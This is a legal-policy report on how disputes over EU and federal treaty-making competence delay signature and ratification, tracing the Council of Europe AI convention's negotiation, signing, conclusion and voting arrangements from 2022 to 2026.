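# Disputes over treaty-making authority and delayed signatures: lessons for international AI agreements

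## Who may make a treaty, and how a dispute over that power causes delay

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. Most parties are states, but some international organisations may also join treaties. One is the European Union (EU), which has 27 member states. According to the Council of the EU's *International agreements and the role of the Council*, the EU has negotiated and concluded more than 1,000 agreements with other countries and organisations.

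In many governments, different levels share the power to make treaties or carry them out. The EU shares that power with its member states. Canada's federal government can make treaty commitments that only its provinces can enact. Lawyers call a level of government's legal power to act on a subject its competence. When two levels disagree about competence, or when both have to agree, a treaty may wait for years, lose some of its content or never take effect for that government, even if every other party is happy with it.

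On 5 September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature. A binding treaty on the safety of the most capable AI systems would go further, and several of the governments it would need to include divide their powers in the ways described here.

### From mandate to entry into force

A government first gives its negotiators a mandate, which authorises them to negotiate a treaty and sets their aims. They work out a text with the other governments' negotiators, and the governments then sign it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, signature usually creates no positive duties under the treaty. It signals that the state intends to join later, and it obliges the state in the meantime to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

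A state becomes bound through ratification, when it deposits a signed document with whoever keeps the treaty, often the UN Secretary-General. Many constitutions require a vote in the national parliament before the government may ratify, but the vote alone does not bind the state abroad. The treaty enters into force last, usually once a set number of states have ratified it.

The gap between signing and ratifying a treaty is meant to give a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. This gap usually has no time limit, so a dispute between levels of government over who has authority can leave a signed treaty unratified indefinitely.

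A state has good reason to settle a dispute over who can make treaties before it ratifies one. Under Article 46 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot normally invalidate its consent to a treaty by arguing that the wrong part of its government gave it, unless the breach of domestic law was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A mistake about competence can therefore leave the state bound by duties it has no lawful way to perform.

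States can avoid waiting for a treaty to enter into force by applying all or part of it provisionally. A 1994 agreement on the deep seabed, which modified the UN's Law of the Sea Convention, set 16 November 1994 as the date its provisional application would start if it was not yet in force. Provisional application is less secure than ratification, since a state may end it by its own decision at any time unless the treaty rules that out. A government can also provisionally apply only what falls within its competence. When the EU and its member states both intend to join a treaty, the Council of the EU, the body of member state ministers, usually limits provisional application to the parts within EU competence.

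### How the EU came to hold treaty power

The EU has only the powers its member states have given it, and the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (TFEU) contains most of the detail. Its opening part, *Part One Principles*, sorts subjects by competence and gives the EU exclusive competence over five: the customs union, the competition rules that the internal market needs, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy, and trade policy. Member states may act on these subjects only when the EU empowers them or when they are carrying out EU acts.

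The EU and its member states share competence over a longer list of subjects, including the internal market, the environment, energy, transport, consumer protection, and justice and security. Member states may act on these subjects to the extent that the EU has not. On a few others, such as health, industry, culture and education, the EU may only support what member states do.

Competence over treaties can change even when the list stays the same. Under Article 3(2), the EU alone may conclude an agreement where an EU law provides for it, where the EU needs it to use an internal power, or where it might affect common EU rules or change their scope. The third ground causes most of the disputes, and it originated in one about lorry drivers.

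In January 1962 five of the six members of the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, signed a European agreement on the work of road transport crews, known as ERTA in English and AETR in French. Too few countries ratified it for it to enter into force. Talks on a revised version began in 1967. In March 1969, during the talks, the Community passed its own regulation on drivers' hours. A year later the Council decided that the six governments would finish the negotiations and become the parties themselves. The European Commission, the Community's executive, asked the Court of Justice to annul that decision, arguing that the Community alone now had the power to negotiate.

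The Commission won on the principle. The Court of Justice (1971) held that whenever the Community adopts common rules to carry out a common policy, member states lose the right, "acting individually or even collectively", to take on obligations towards other countries that affect those rules. The founding treaty did not expressly give the Community power to make transport agreements, but the Court derived that power from the treaty's general scheme and from the 1969 regulation. It reasoned that separate action by the states would be incompatible with a single market and with the uniform application of Community law.

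The Commission nevertheless lost the case. Much of the negotiating had taken place before the regulation existed, when competence still lay with the member states. The Court reasoned that telling the other countries at that late stage that the power had moved "might well have jeopardized the successful outcome of the negotiations", and the Commission's own representative had admitted this. The Commission also had not made a formal proposal or claimed its right to negotiate. The governments could therefore finish the negotiations, provided they acted jointly and on the Community's behalf. The lawsuit did not delay the revised agreement, which had been open for signature since July 1970, nine months before the judgment.

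ERTA established that the division of treaty-making powers between the EU and its member states can change during a negotiation, even if the founding treaties do not. Each new EU law may transfer some of that power to the EU. The law and the planned treaty need not overlap completely. In later cases the Court has found it enough that EU rules already cover the area to a large extent. However, where EU law sets only minimum standards, member states remain free to do more at home and so may also promise more abroad. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is a body of common rules, so a treaty on AI raises the ERTA question wherever its duties overlap with the Act.

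### The Article 218 procedure

When the EU has competence, it follows Article 218 of the TFEU. The Commission recommends opening negotiations to the Council. If the agreement relates exclusively or principally to foreign and security policy, the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, makes the recommendation instead. The Council decides whether to open negotiations and names the negotiator, usually the Commission. It may also give the negotiator directives on what to seek, and it may appoint a special committee that the negotiator must consult.

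Once there is a text, the negotiator proposes that the EU sign it, and the Council decides whether to sign and, if necessary, whether to apply the agreement provisionally. The Council then makes a second decision, again on the negotiator's proposal, to conclude the agreement, which is the EU's version of ratification.

The Council normally votes by qualified majority at every stage. For a Commission proposal, that usually means 55% of the member states (currently 15 of 27) representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council must be unanimous for association agreements, certain cooperation agreements with candidate countries, and agreements in a field where EU legislation itself needs unanimity, such as taxation. Article 207(4) also requires unanimity for some trade agreements on services, intellectual property and foreign investment. A single government can therefore block certain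 treaties even when nobody disputes that the EU may conclude them alone.

The European Parliament can veto many international agreements. The Council needs its consent for association agreements, for agreements that set up a specific institutional framework or have important budgetary implications, for accession to the European Convention on Human Rights, and for any agreement in a field where the Parliament legislates jointly with the Council or must consent to legislation. Mańko (2024), in *The European Parliament's role in concluding international agreements*, writes that this role corresponds to the Parliament's law-making powers. On most other subjects the Parliament gives an opinion, and the Council may act without one if the Parliament misses a deadline.

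The European Parliament has only a right to be informed about agreements that fall exclusively under foreign and security policy. The Parliament and the Council passed the AI Act jointly, so a treaty covering the same subjects would need the Parliament's consent, but a treaty confined to military uses and framed as security policy might not.

Any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission may also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. The question may concern the power to make the agreement as well as its content. If the Court finds the agreement incompatible, it may not enter into force for the EU unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the EU treaties. Article 218 sets no deadline for the Court. *The Haunted EU-Mercosur Agreement*, from the American Society of International Law, reports that the Parliament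 made such a request on 21 January 2026, five days after the EU signed its agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur.

### EU-only and mixed agreements

An EU-only agreement is a treaty that the EU joins without its member states. In a mixed agreement, the EU and its member states all become parties, and the agreement takes full effect only after every member state has approved it, usually through its national parliament. Mixed agreements are an unusual feature of the EU. The TFEU hardly mentions them, but they became common early on.

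The law often does not determine whether the EU concludes a treaty alone or together with its member states, as a mixed agreement. Van der Loo and Wessel (2017) distinguish mandatory from optional mixed agreements. The member states have to join if part of a treaty lies outside EU competence, and they cannot join if the whole treaty lies within exclusive EU competence. In the large area of shared competence between these two cases, the Council chooses whether they join.

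For a while even specialists doubted that the EU could act alone under shared competence. In a 2017 opinion on the EU's trade agreement with Singapore, the Court appeared to hold that the member states had to be parties to anything under shared competence. It corrected that impression later the same year, in a case about the international rail organisation OTIF. *Some Thoughts on Facultative and Obligatory Mixity after Singapore and COTIF* (Prete, 2018) explains that the Court said it had merely acknowledged that there was no majority in the Council for the EU to act alone. *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)* (Niedźwiedź, 2020) sums up the result as "shared is not always mixed", meaning that an agreement under shared competence does not always need the member states as parties.

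When a government insists that its parliament must approve a treaty, it may be stating a legal requirement or a political preference, and outsiders can easily confuse the two. Prete thinks the Singapore agreement's investor tribunals may have made approval by national parliaments legally necessary, since the tribunals took disputes away from national courts, but he admits that the Court's reasoning on this point is thin.

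Mixed agreements also slow the EU's own decision. The Council has often waited for the "common accord" of the member states, meaning that all of them agree to be bound, before concluding a mixed agreement for the EU. The EU signed the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, in June 2017 but did not go on to conclude it. Two years later the Parliament asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the Council was allowed to wait. In October 2021 the Court answered in *Opinion 1/19 Istanbul Convention* (2021) that the Council may choose to wait for political reasons, but may not make common accord a condition, because that would give each government a veto over a decision that the TFEU assigns to a qualified majority. Such a majority may close the debate and vote at any time.

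The EU concluded the convention in 2023, six years after signing it. The Court's procedure took 27 months of that time. The legal dispute does not explain the whole delay, because many member states also opposed ratification. Waiting for common accord gave them an apparently lawful way to delay a vote they might have lost.

### Federal states

Disputes in the EU are usually about who may join a treaty, whereas in a federation the central government can generally join but may be unable to carry out the treaty's obligations. Canada is the standard example. Its federal government may sign and ratify treaties on any subject, but since the Labour Conventions case of 1937, a treaty has not expanded the federal Parliament's power to legislate. If a treaty requires laws on provincial subjects, the provinces must pass them. The federal government can wait for the provinces to agree before it ratifies,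 or it can ratify first and risk a breach that it has no power to fix.

In other federations, joining a treaty expands the national government's power to make laws. Article 253 of India's constitution lets the national parliament pass any law needed to carry out a treaty, even on subjects normally left to the states. Australia's High Court reached a similar result in 1983, when it upheld federal measures that stopped Tasmania from damming a river in a World Heritage area. *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) supports a similar rule in the United States. This rule lets the national government carry out the treaties it joins, but it gives state governments a reason to oppose a treaty, because joining it may shift power away from them.

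Germany's federal states may make treaties on subjects where they hold the power to legislate. Under a 1957 arrangement, the federal government also seeks their consent before it binds the country on subjects that are exclusively theirs. Belgium gives its regions and language communities a larger role. They conclude their own treaties within their powers, and a treaty that covers both federal and regional subjects needs the assent of the regional parliaments as well as the federal one. A mixed EU agreement can therefore face several parliamentary votes in Belgium alone. In October 2016, Wallonia, the Brussels region and the French-speaking community delayed the signing of the EU's trade agreement with Canada by withholding their approval.

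### Four points where a dispute bites

The earliest dispute in making a treaty is over who negotiates it. In December 2011 the Council of the European Union and the member states' governments decided that the Commission and the states would jointly negotiate a Council of Europe convention protecting broadcasters' rights. The Commission objected that only the EU had the power to negotiate on this subject. In *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014), the CJEU upheld the objection under Article 3(2) TFEU and annulled the decision, almost three years after it was made.

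Once a treaty is ready to sign, the question is who signs it and for which parts. The Commission's proposal for signing the Istanbul Convention did not get enough support in the Council, so the ministers limited the EU's signature to the matters they regarded as exclusive EU competence. They then split the signing into two decisions, one on judicial cooperation in criminal matters and one on asylum, to fit Ireland's special position in those fields. The EU signed the treaty on these terms.

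Disputes over treaty-making power can also concern whose parliaments must approve a treaty. The Marrakesh Treaty, which makes it easier to produce and share books in formats that blind people can read, was finalized in June 2013. The Commission had negotiated for the EU, but Verellen's *Opinion 3/15 on the Marrakesh Treaty* observes that ratification was slow while governments disputed whether the EU could conclude the treaty without them. The Court ruled in February 2017 that it could, so no national parliament had to approve. The EU ratified in October 2018, more than five years after the text was final. Because the treaty's content was far less controversial than that of the Istanbul Convention, it comes closest, of the EU examples here, to showing delay caused by the competence question itself.

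Disputes can also continue after a treaty enters into force, because someone has to carry it out and vote in the bodies it sets up. Both the EU and most of its member states belong to OTIF, the rail organisation. On matters of exclusive EU competence, the EU casts its member states' votes for them. On shared matters, either the EU or the states vote, but not both. The Council of the European Union's *OTIF* (2025), a note for a committee meeting in December 2025, divides speaking and voting rights item by item. The Commission was to speak and vote on digital ticketing. On three mixed items, the Commission and the country holding the Council's presidency were to present the common position, and the Commission was to vote. On seven others, both were again to present the position, but the member states were to vote. The position took two weeks to draft, and the main changes concerned competence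 and voting rights.

The arrangement broke down in public at an OTIF session that opened in Berne on 25 June 2014. The Council had settled the division of votes the day before. Germany disagreed with it, voted against two proposed amendments that the EU position supported, and openly contested the EU's right to vote on one of them. The Commission sued, and the CJEU ruled against Germany in *Commission v Germany* in March 2019, nearly five years after the vote.

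## The Council of Europe AI convention, 2022–2024: who negotiates for Europe

The drafters of the first binding treaty on AI had not yet agreed on any article when a dispute began over who would negotiate for Europe. The Council of Europe started exploring the idea of a treaty in 2019, and its new drafting body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, first met in April 2022. According to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the committee had until 15 November 2023 to produce a draft. On 30 June 2022 the Council of Europe's ministers instructed the committee to write a binding treaty. Its chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, then proposed a first text, known as the zero draft.

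All 27 EU states belong to the Council of Europe, so each had its own seat on the committee. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico took part as observers and could join the treaty once it was finished.

### The session that moved to January

The Commission asked the Council of the EU for a negotiating mandate on 18 August 2022. The drafting committee had planned sessions for 21–23 September and 23–25 November, and the first opened before the EU's ministers had decided. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), the EU's delegation explained that until the ministers decided, the Commission and the EU's member states could ask questions about the zero draft but could not take an official position on it. This restriction applied to 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members.

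According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), the September session set the next one for 11–13 January 2023. This was seven weeks later than planned. In *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), Global Partners Digital, a civil society group and observer at the talks, blamed the delay on the EU's surprise statement.

The committee lost more than seven weeks, because the January session also had a shorter agenda. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2022) shows that the committee's steering group gave the session only two main items: a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, and the treaty's final provisions, which deal with matters such as signature and entry into force. Discussion of the chapter on risk was put off until February 2023. Non-European delegations had also asked in September to settle the treaty's general direction before going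 through the draft in detail, so the EU was not alone in wanting a slower start.

The Council of the EU adopted the mandate on 21 November, two days before the abandoned session would have opened. If the session had gone ahead, the Commission could have spoken but would have had almost no time to work out positions with the member states.

### A claim that rested on a draft law

The Commission relied on ERTA to argue that it should negotiate alone, because the convention might affect common EU rules. It added that the test also covers foreseeable EU law, and cited three rulings, including the one on broadcasters' rights. It had proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and found a "very significant overlap" between that proposal and the zero draft.

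It also listed many laws already in force, on product safety, online services, personal data, discrimination and criminal trials. These alone would have made a weaker case because some, such as the directive on victims of crime, set only minimum standards. The claim to the whole subject therefore depended heavily on the AI Act, which the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating.

The AI Act was certain enough for the EU to claim exclusive power, but not certain enough for the Commission to know which treaty terms it could accept. The EU had to wait three months for a mandate and until 2024 for a settled Act. At the January session, the EU's representatives had their mandate but still stressed that the timetable was ambitious and that the convention might be finished after the Act, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's report *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial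 Intelligence (CAI)* (2023).

### Options A and B

On 7 October 2022 the Czech presidency of the Council of the European Union circulated two versions of a negotiating mandate, looking for one that the member states would accept. Both appear in full in the Council's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). Both allowed the Commission to negotiate only on matters of exclusive EU competence and named Article 114 TFEU, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the single market, as the legal basis.

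The convention's zero draft excluded national defence but not national security. The proposed AI Act did not cover national security, which the EU's founding treaties leave to each member state.

Option A allowed for a convention that might cover national security. It added a recital (one of the numbered reasons at the start of an EU act) stating that national security "should remain the sole responsibility of each Member State". It also provided for close cooperation between the Commission and the member states where the subject fell partly within EU competence and partly within national competence. This would let governments speak for themselves on security.

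Under Option B, the EU would try to keep national security out of the convention altogether by seeking the same scope as the AI Act. This version omitted the recital and the clause on divided competence, and instead required the member states to support the Commission.

Either option would have protected national control over security. Under Option A, the governments kept their place in the negotiations because the treaty might affect their powers. Under Option B, they gave up much of their argument for taking part, in return for a treaty that was not supposed to affect those powers.

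### The mandate and the Commission's objections

The ministers chose Option A on both points. *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (Council of the European Union, 2022) contains the recital on national security and the clause on divided competence, almost word for word. Article 1 authorises the Commission to open negotiations "as regards matters falling within the exclusive competence of the Union". The legal basis is Article 114, together with the procedural rules of Article 218. Another recital preserves the member states' own role in the talks and in deciding later whether to sign and ratify.

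The Council's decision defines the Commission's authority by the limits of exclusive competence, but it does not state which parts of the convention fall within those limits. The clause on divided competence begins "To the extent that", so it applies only if some of the subject matter turns out to belong to the member states.

The Commission objected in a statement attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), five days before the decision was adopted. It called naming a substantive legal basis at this stage "legally incorrect", since a decision to open talks requires only that the EU has some power to act. It argued that nobody could know the right basis before knowing the convention's content, and that the Council could not limit what the other governments chose to raise.

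The dispute was partly about control, because the legal basis of an EU act determines how the Council votes and what role the Parliament has. Naming the single-market power early also framed a human rights treaty as a market measure, although the Commission's argument from the AI Act supported that framing too.

The Commission's other main objection was to the words "exclusive competence". It wanted authority to negotiate on every subject on which the EU has any power, including powers shared with the member states. It warned that the EU would otherwise be less effective if the talks moved on to new subjects. The member states had a reason to refuse, because a wider mandate would have let the Commission negotiate on shared subjects before the Council had chosen between an EU-only and a mixed agreement.

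The Commission then argued that the limit might make no difference because, judging by the zero draft, the entire convention might fall within the EU's exclusive competence anyway. It could therefore read the mandate as covering the whole treaty, while a government could read it as covering only part. The Commission reserved its rights and went ahead. Its 2024 proposal for signing the convention cited a different provision as the basis on which the EU had negotiated: Article 216(1), which lets the EU make treaties that are likely to affect common rules. The ministers had let the talks proceed without settling the dispute, and it returned when the negotiators had to decide how the EU would vote in the treaty's conference.

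### Whether the EU should have waited

Civil society groups objected to the pause almost at once. In a joint statement published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), groups including AlgorithmWatch and Fair Trials argued that the EU had in effect suspended the participation of states that had already helped to prepare the treaty. They accepted that the AI Act and the convention overlapped but denied that this was a reason to stop. The ministries working on the Act, they said, dealt mainly with the single market, while those working on the convention were responsible for fundamental rights.

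Global Partners Digital argued that delay would leave countries outside the EU waiting longer for any binding rules, since the AI Act would reach them only where an AI system affected the EU's market. Delay could also undo progress on human rights protections that the Act lacked. Meanwhile, companies and governments would go on deploying AI without safeguards. The committee's vice-chair, Gregor Strojin, also made this last point, saying, "No regulation is regulation already."

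The pause also put EU governments under two conflicting duties. At the steering group's November meeting, Jan Kleijssen, a senior Council of Europe official, reminded its members that the organisation's deadlines legally bound the member states. But the EU's stance required the same governments to take no position on the text until the Council of the EU had acted.

The legal case for waiting was nevertheless strong. If the EU had exclusive competence, member states would have been acting unlawfully by negotiating separately, and the broadcasters' case had shown that this risk was real. The Commission also could not negotiate without a mandate.

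There was also a practical argument. If the convention had fixed its rules first and the AI Act had then conflicted with them, the EU would have had to change its new law or stay out of the treaty. ICC's account of the January session mentions a similar concern from industry, that a compulsory risk assessment under the convention might conflict with the Act.

The EU's waiting helped bring the convention and the AI Act closer together. The convention's zero draft, January 2023 draft and July 2023 draft each defined an AI system differently. Stoyanova (2025) points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the final definition aligns with the one in the AI Act. The wait was not the only reason, because both texts follow a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised in November 2023.

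The committee finished the convention's text in March 2024 instead of November 2023, about four months late, and the Council of Europe adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. Only part of that delay came from the missing mandate. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported in June that the committee had cancelled the September session meant to endorse the text, and that its timetable now matched the AI Act's. The report also described four or five extra closed meetings to resolve disagreements, the largest of which was over private companies.

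### Article 3

Article 3 sets the convention's scope and deals with the questions on which the negotiators disagreed most. Each party must apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities and, as Marcu (2024) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by private actors working on their behalf. The convention therefore covers a company that runs a benefits system for a government.

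For all other private activity, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. It can apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, or take "other appropriate measures" instead. It must announce its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

The other paragraphs exclude whole subjects or allow parties to do so. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

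Four Council of Europe drafts show when each rule changed: the *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention* (2023) and the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the committee issued in December.

| Text | Private companies | National security | National defence | Research |
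|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Covered like public bodies | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| 6 January 2023 | Covered, with duties for essential services | Covered | Excluded | No exclusion |
| 7 July 2023 | No separate mention; scope depends on the risk to rights | Exceptions to the principles where existing law allows | Same exceptions | Excluded unless testing could interfere with rights |
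| 18 December 2023 | Three rival options | Four rival options | Proposed exclusion | Rival options |
| 17 May 2024 (final) | Each party chooses how to address the risks | Parties need not apply the convention | Excluded | Excluded before release, unless testing could interfere with rights |

In December 2023 the negotiators were still considering three options for companies: treat them the same as public bodies, require parties only to take "appropriate steps" on them, or cover them but let parties address the risks "progressively". The final rule is closest to the second option, with the declaration added.

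### American pressure and EU competence

The United States led the campaign to leave companies out of the convention. According to Euractiv, it had the support of the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. By mid-2023 it was proposing an opt-in, under which the convention would cover only public bodies unless a party declared otherwise. The EU opposed this. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* describes the resulting stalemate and the Commission's offer of an opt-out to meet American concerns. Under an opt-out, the convention would have covered companies by default, and a government wanting to exempt them would have had to do so publicly.

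The timing suggests that EU competence did not cause this change. Some delegations already wanted a focus on the public sector in September 2022, at a session where EU states could only ask questions. The chair's January 2023 draft, issued after the pause, still covered public and private actors. The explicit reference to private actors disappeared between January and July 2023, when the EU had its mandate and was arguing against the American position. Under both of the Czech presidency's options, the Commission was also to seek rules for public and private entities.

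EU competence may have had a weaker, indirect effect. The AI Act would bind companies in the EU regardless of Article 3, so the Commission could give way on the treaty without lowering protection at home. People in countries with no such law had more to lose from a compromise. If the 27 governments had negotiated separately, some might have held out longer, or some might have sided with Washington.

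The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of national parliamentarians, welcomed the finished text but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reported. Stoyanova also argues that the negotiators lowered the treaty's protection, partly by covering companies only indirectly, but she does not think that its general wording necessarily weakens the obligations. The idea of a framework convention, which sets broad principles and lets each state decide how to carry them out, dates from a feasibility study of December 2020, long before the argument over the mandate.

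The removal of the list of banned practices fits the dispute's timing better. The zero draft would have banned social scoring that limits access to essential services, and the use of biometrics by public authorities to identify people or infer their emotions. The January 2023 draft did not include these bans. For two of the months between these drafts, the EU's members could not officially defend the bans. But governments outside the EU also had doubts about detailed binding rules, and the chair wrote the new draft, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the dispute caused the change. The final convention only requires parties to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban.

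The exclusions in Article 3 have different origins. The defence exclusion was in the zero draft and comes from the Council of Europe's statute, which puts defence outside its remit. The research exclusion closely resembles one in the AI Act, and neither exclusion covers testing in real-world conditions, so alignment with EU law probably helped to shape the convention's version. The final national security rule gives EU governments much of what Option B was meant to achieve, even though they had adopted Option A. Other countries also wanted a broad exemption, so EU competence was at most one cause among several.

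It is hard to say more firmly who negotiated for Europe because the drafting was closed. In September 2022 the United States proposed that only potential parties take part in drafting, which shut out civil society and companies. ICC disputed that the committee had ever properly agreed to this. In January 2023 several delegations, including those of EU members Slovenia and Austria, seemed open to involving the observers again. The EU's representatives and the United Kingdom then argued for keeping the rule, and the other countries agreed.

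## The Council of Europe AI convention, 2024–2026: who signs, ratifies and votes

When the EU's ministers authorised negotiations on the AI convention in 2022, they left open which parts of it fell within the EU's exclusive competence. They had to settle this before 5 September 2024, when the Council of Europe planned to open the finished text for signature at a meeting of justice ministers in Vilnius. By then the Council of the EU had to decide whether the EU would sign alone or together with its member states.

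### Ten weeks to a signature

On 26 June 2024 the European Commission proposed that the EU sign alone. Its *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) argues that the convention and the AI Act both cover public and private bodies and both leave out national security, defence and research. Joining the convention might therefore affect common EU rules, and that possibility gives the EU exclusive competence under Article 3(2) TFEU. The Commission cited the EU Court of Justice's rulings on broadcasters' rights and the Marrakesh Treaty.

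The proposed decision had only two articles and dealt with little besides the signature, but the member states wanted it to cover more. Hungary, which held the Council's presidency, drew up a compromise text by 10 July, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024), a file of papers on the negotiation. On 24 July the member states' ambassadors in Brussels settled on a revised version. They also chose a written procedure, in which governments vote by email, according to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024).

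The Council of the EU's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024), on which the governments voted, kept the Commission's conclusion that only the EU should join but added conditions the Commission had not proposed. The EU would try to get 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the convention's governing body. Each member state could send one representative to its meetings as part of the EU delegation, and the Commission would not discuss national security there. The decision also left open who could make later treaties on AI.

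On 28 August, the last day of the written procedure, the Council extended the deadline for replies from 14:00 (Council of the EU, earlier notice, 2024) to 18:00 (Council of the EU, *Written Procedure to adopt the Council Decision on the signing*, 2024). The procedure closed at 20:02. The extension may mean only that some capitals were slow to answer. Twenty-four governments voted in favour and three abstained (Council of the EU, *End of Written Procedure*, 2024). The notice gives only the totals, so it is unclear whether the abstainers included Portugal and France, which both attached statements. A qualified majority was enough, so no single government could have blocked the decision.

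The Commission also attached a statement, part of which concerned who signs. Article 2 of the decision provided that the Commission "shall ensure the signing" of the convention. The Commission did not object to signing, but it denied that the Council could instruct it to. In April 2024 the Court of Justice had decided Case C-551/21, a dispute over a fisheries protocol with Gabon in which the Council had let its own president choose the signatory. The Commission took the judgment to mean that it alone has the power to arrange the signature of treaties outside foreign and security policy.

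That argument had no practical effect. Věra Jourová, a Commission vice-president, signed for the EU in Vilnius on 5 September, according to *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service. This was the first possible day and ten weeks, including August, after the Commission's proposal, so the disputes over competence did not delay the EU's signature.

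### The argument from the AI Act

When ministers decided to conclude the convention on 21 April 2026, they restated the case for exclusive competence in its final form. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) argues that the AI Act's harmonised rules on selling and using AI systems apply directly in every member state, and that the convention overlaps with the Act "to a large extent" in whom it covers, what it covers and what it requires. It also overlaps with other EU laws, including those on discrimination, personal data, online platforms, political advertising and defective products. The decision argues that concluding the convention may therefore affect common EU rules or alter their scope, so the EU has exclusive competence and only the EU should become a party.

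The ministers' wording is more careful than the Commission's in June 2024. The Commission wrote that the convention's scope "coincides" with the AI Act's and that the Act's rules were "fully harmonised". The ministers changed this to a large overlap and to rules "generally based on full harmonisation". The second change matters because the claim of full harmonisation is weak in places. The two anti-discrimination directives on the ministers' list, for example, set only minimum standards, so they add little support, and the claim depends mostly on the AI Act.

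The Act does not cover every article of the convention. Parties must, for example, seek public discussion of important questions about AI and encourage digital skills across the population. In education, the EU may only support what member states do. But these duties are loosely worded and make up a small part of the convention, and the Court's test is how far EU law covers the area as a whole. On that test, the ministers' argument seems sound for most of the text.

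Portugal thought the argument failed on national security. In its statement of 27 August 2024, it argued that Article 3 of the convention does not completely exclude national security, because the exemption applies on the understanding that security activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. The AI Act does exclude national security. Portugal therefore concluded that the convention covers matters of shared competence that Article 3(2) TFEU does not transfer to the EU.

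Portugal's objection depends on whether the understanding creates a new duty. If it only records obligations that states already have under human rights law, the convention adds nothing on security and the EU can conclude it alone. The reference to "applicable international law" supports this reading. The reference to democratic institutions is harder to trace to an existing obligation and may create a new one. If it does, Portugal had a stronger case than it argued, because national security is the responsibility of each member state and is not shared with the EU.

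Portugal did not ask to join the convention in its own right. It said only that it was of the greatest importance for the EU to have 27 votes, and it promised to interpret the convention in the light of EU law. It could have asked the Court of Justice for an opinion, a procedure that had taken more than two years for the Istanbul Convention. Instead, Portugal recorded its disagreement in the minutes. This caused no delay, but the Court has not tested the claim to exclusive competence.

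Article 216(2) TFEU nevertheless makes the EU's agreements binding on the member states as a matter of EU law, even when they are not parties. The ministers also decided that the EU will carry out the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law. Article 3 of the convention offers two options for private companies. In its formal declaration, the EU chose to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them by implementing the AI Act.

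Governments deliberately limited what their acceptance would mean for later treaties. Under recital 8 of the 2026 decision, the EU is to assess the division of competence afresh for any amendment to this convention and any future agreement in the Council of Europe or elsewhere, "including in the area of AI". Each assessment is to be based on the features of the instrument concerned. Under the same recital, the EU and its member states should both keep a "direct and active role".

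A recital cannot change the EU treaties. If a later AI treaty overlapped with the AI Act as much as this one does, the EU would have exclusive competence over it, whatever ministers wrote in 2026. The recital matters more as a political warning. A treaty on the safety of the most capable AI systems might cover inspections, security services or military uses, which have little to do with the AI Act, and several governments have already reserved the right to argue that such a treaty needs their own signatures. Negotiators should not assume that the EU-only solution of 2024 will work again.

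### Twenty-seven votes

Once the convention is in force, its parties will meet as the Conference of the Parties. Article 23, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025), allows the conference to recommend how to interpret and apply the convention, consider amendments and help settle disputes. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force. The convention does not fix how many votes each party has, so the rules will have to set this.

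If all 27 member states had joined, they could have expected one vote each. If the EU joins alone, it might get a single vote for all of them, so the ministers want it to have 27 votes.

The other parties have some reason to resist, because the EU is asking for votes on behalf of member states that have not joined the convention. Treaties that admit the EU usually tie its votes to its members' participation. Under Article 25 of the Paris climate agreement, for example, the EU may cast as many votes as it has member states that are parties. That formula would give the EU no votes under the AI convention, because none of its member states is a party.

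The convention had 21 signatories in October 2026. If all of them joined, and the EU had 27 votes and every other party had one, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes, a majority on its own. With the minimum of five parties, it would hold 27 of 31. It would keep its majority until 27 other parties had joined.

How much the EU's number of votes matters depends on the rest of the rules. If the conference decides everything by consensus, a party with one vote can block a decision as easily as a party with 27. Even if the EU were outvoted in the conference, an amendment could not take effect without its acceptance, because every party must accept an amendment first. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, where each EU state has its own seat, must also approve it. The 27 votes would matter mainly if the conference could adopt recommendations or opinions by majority.

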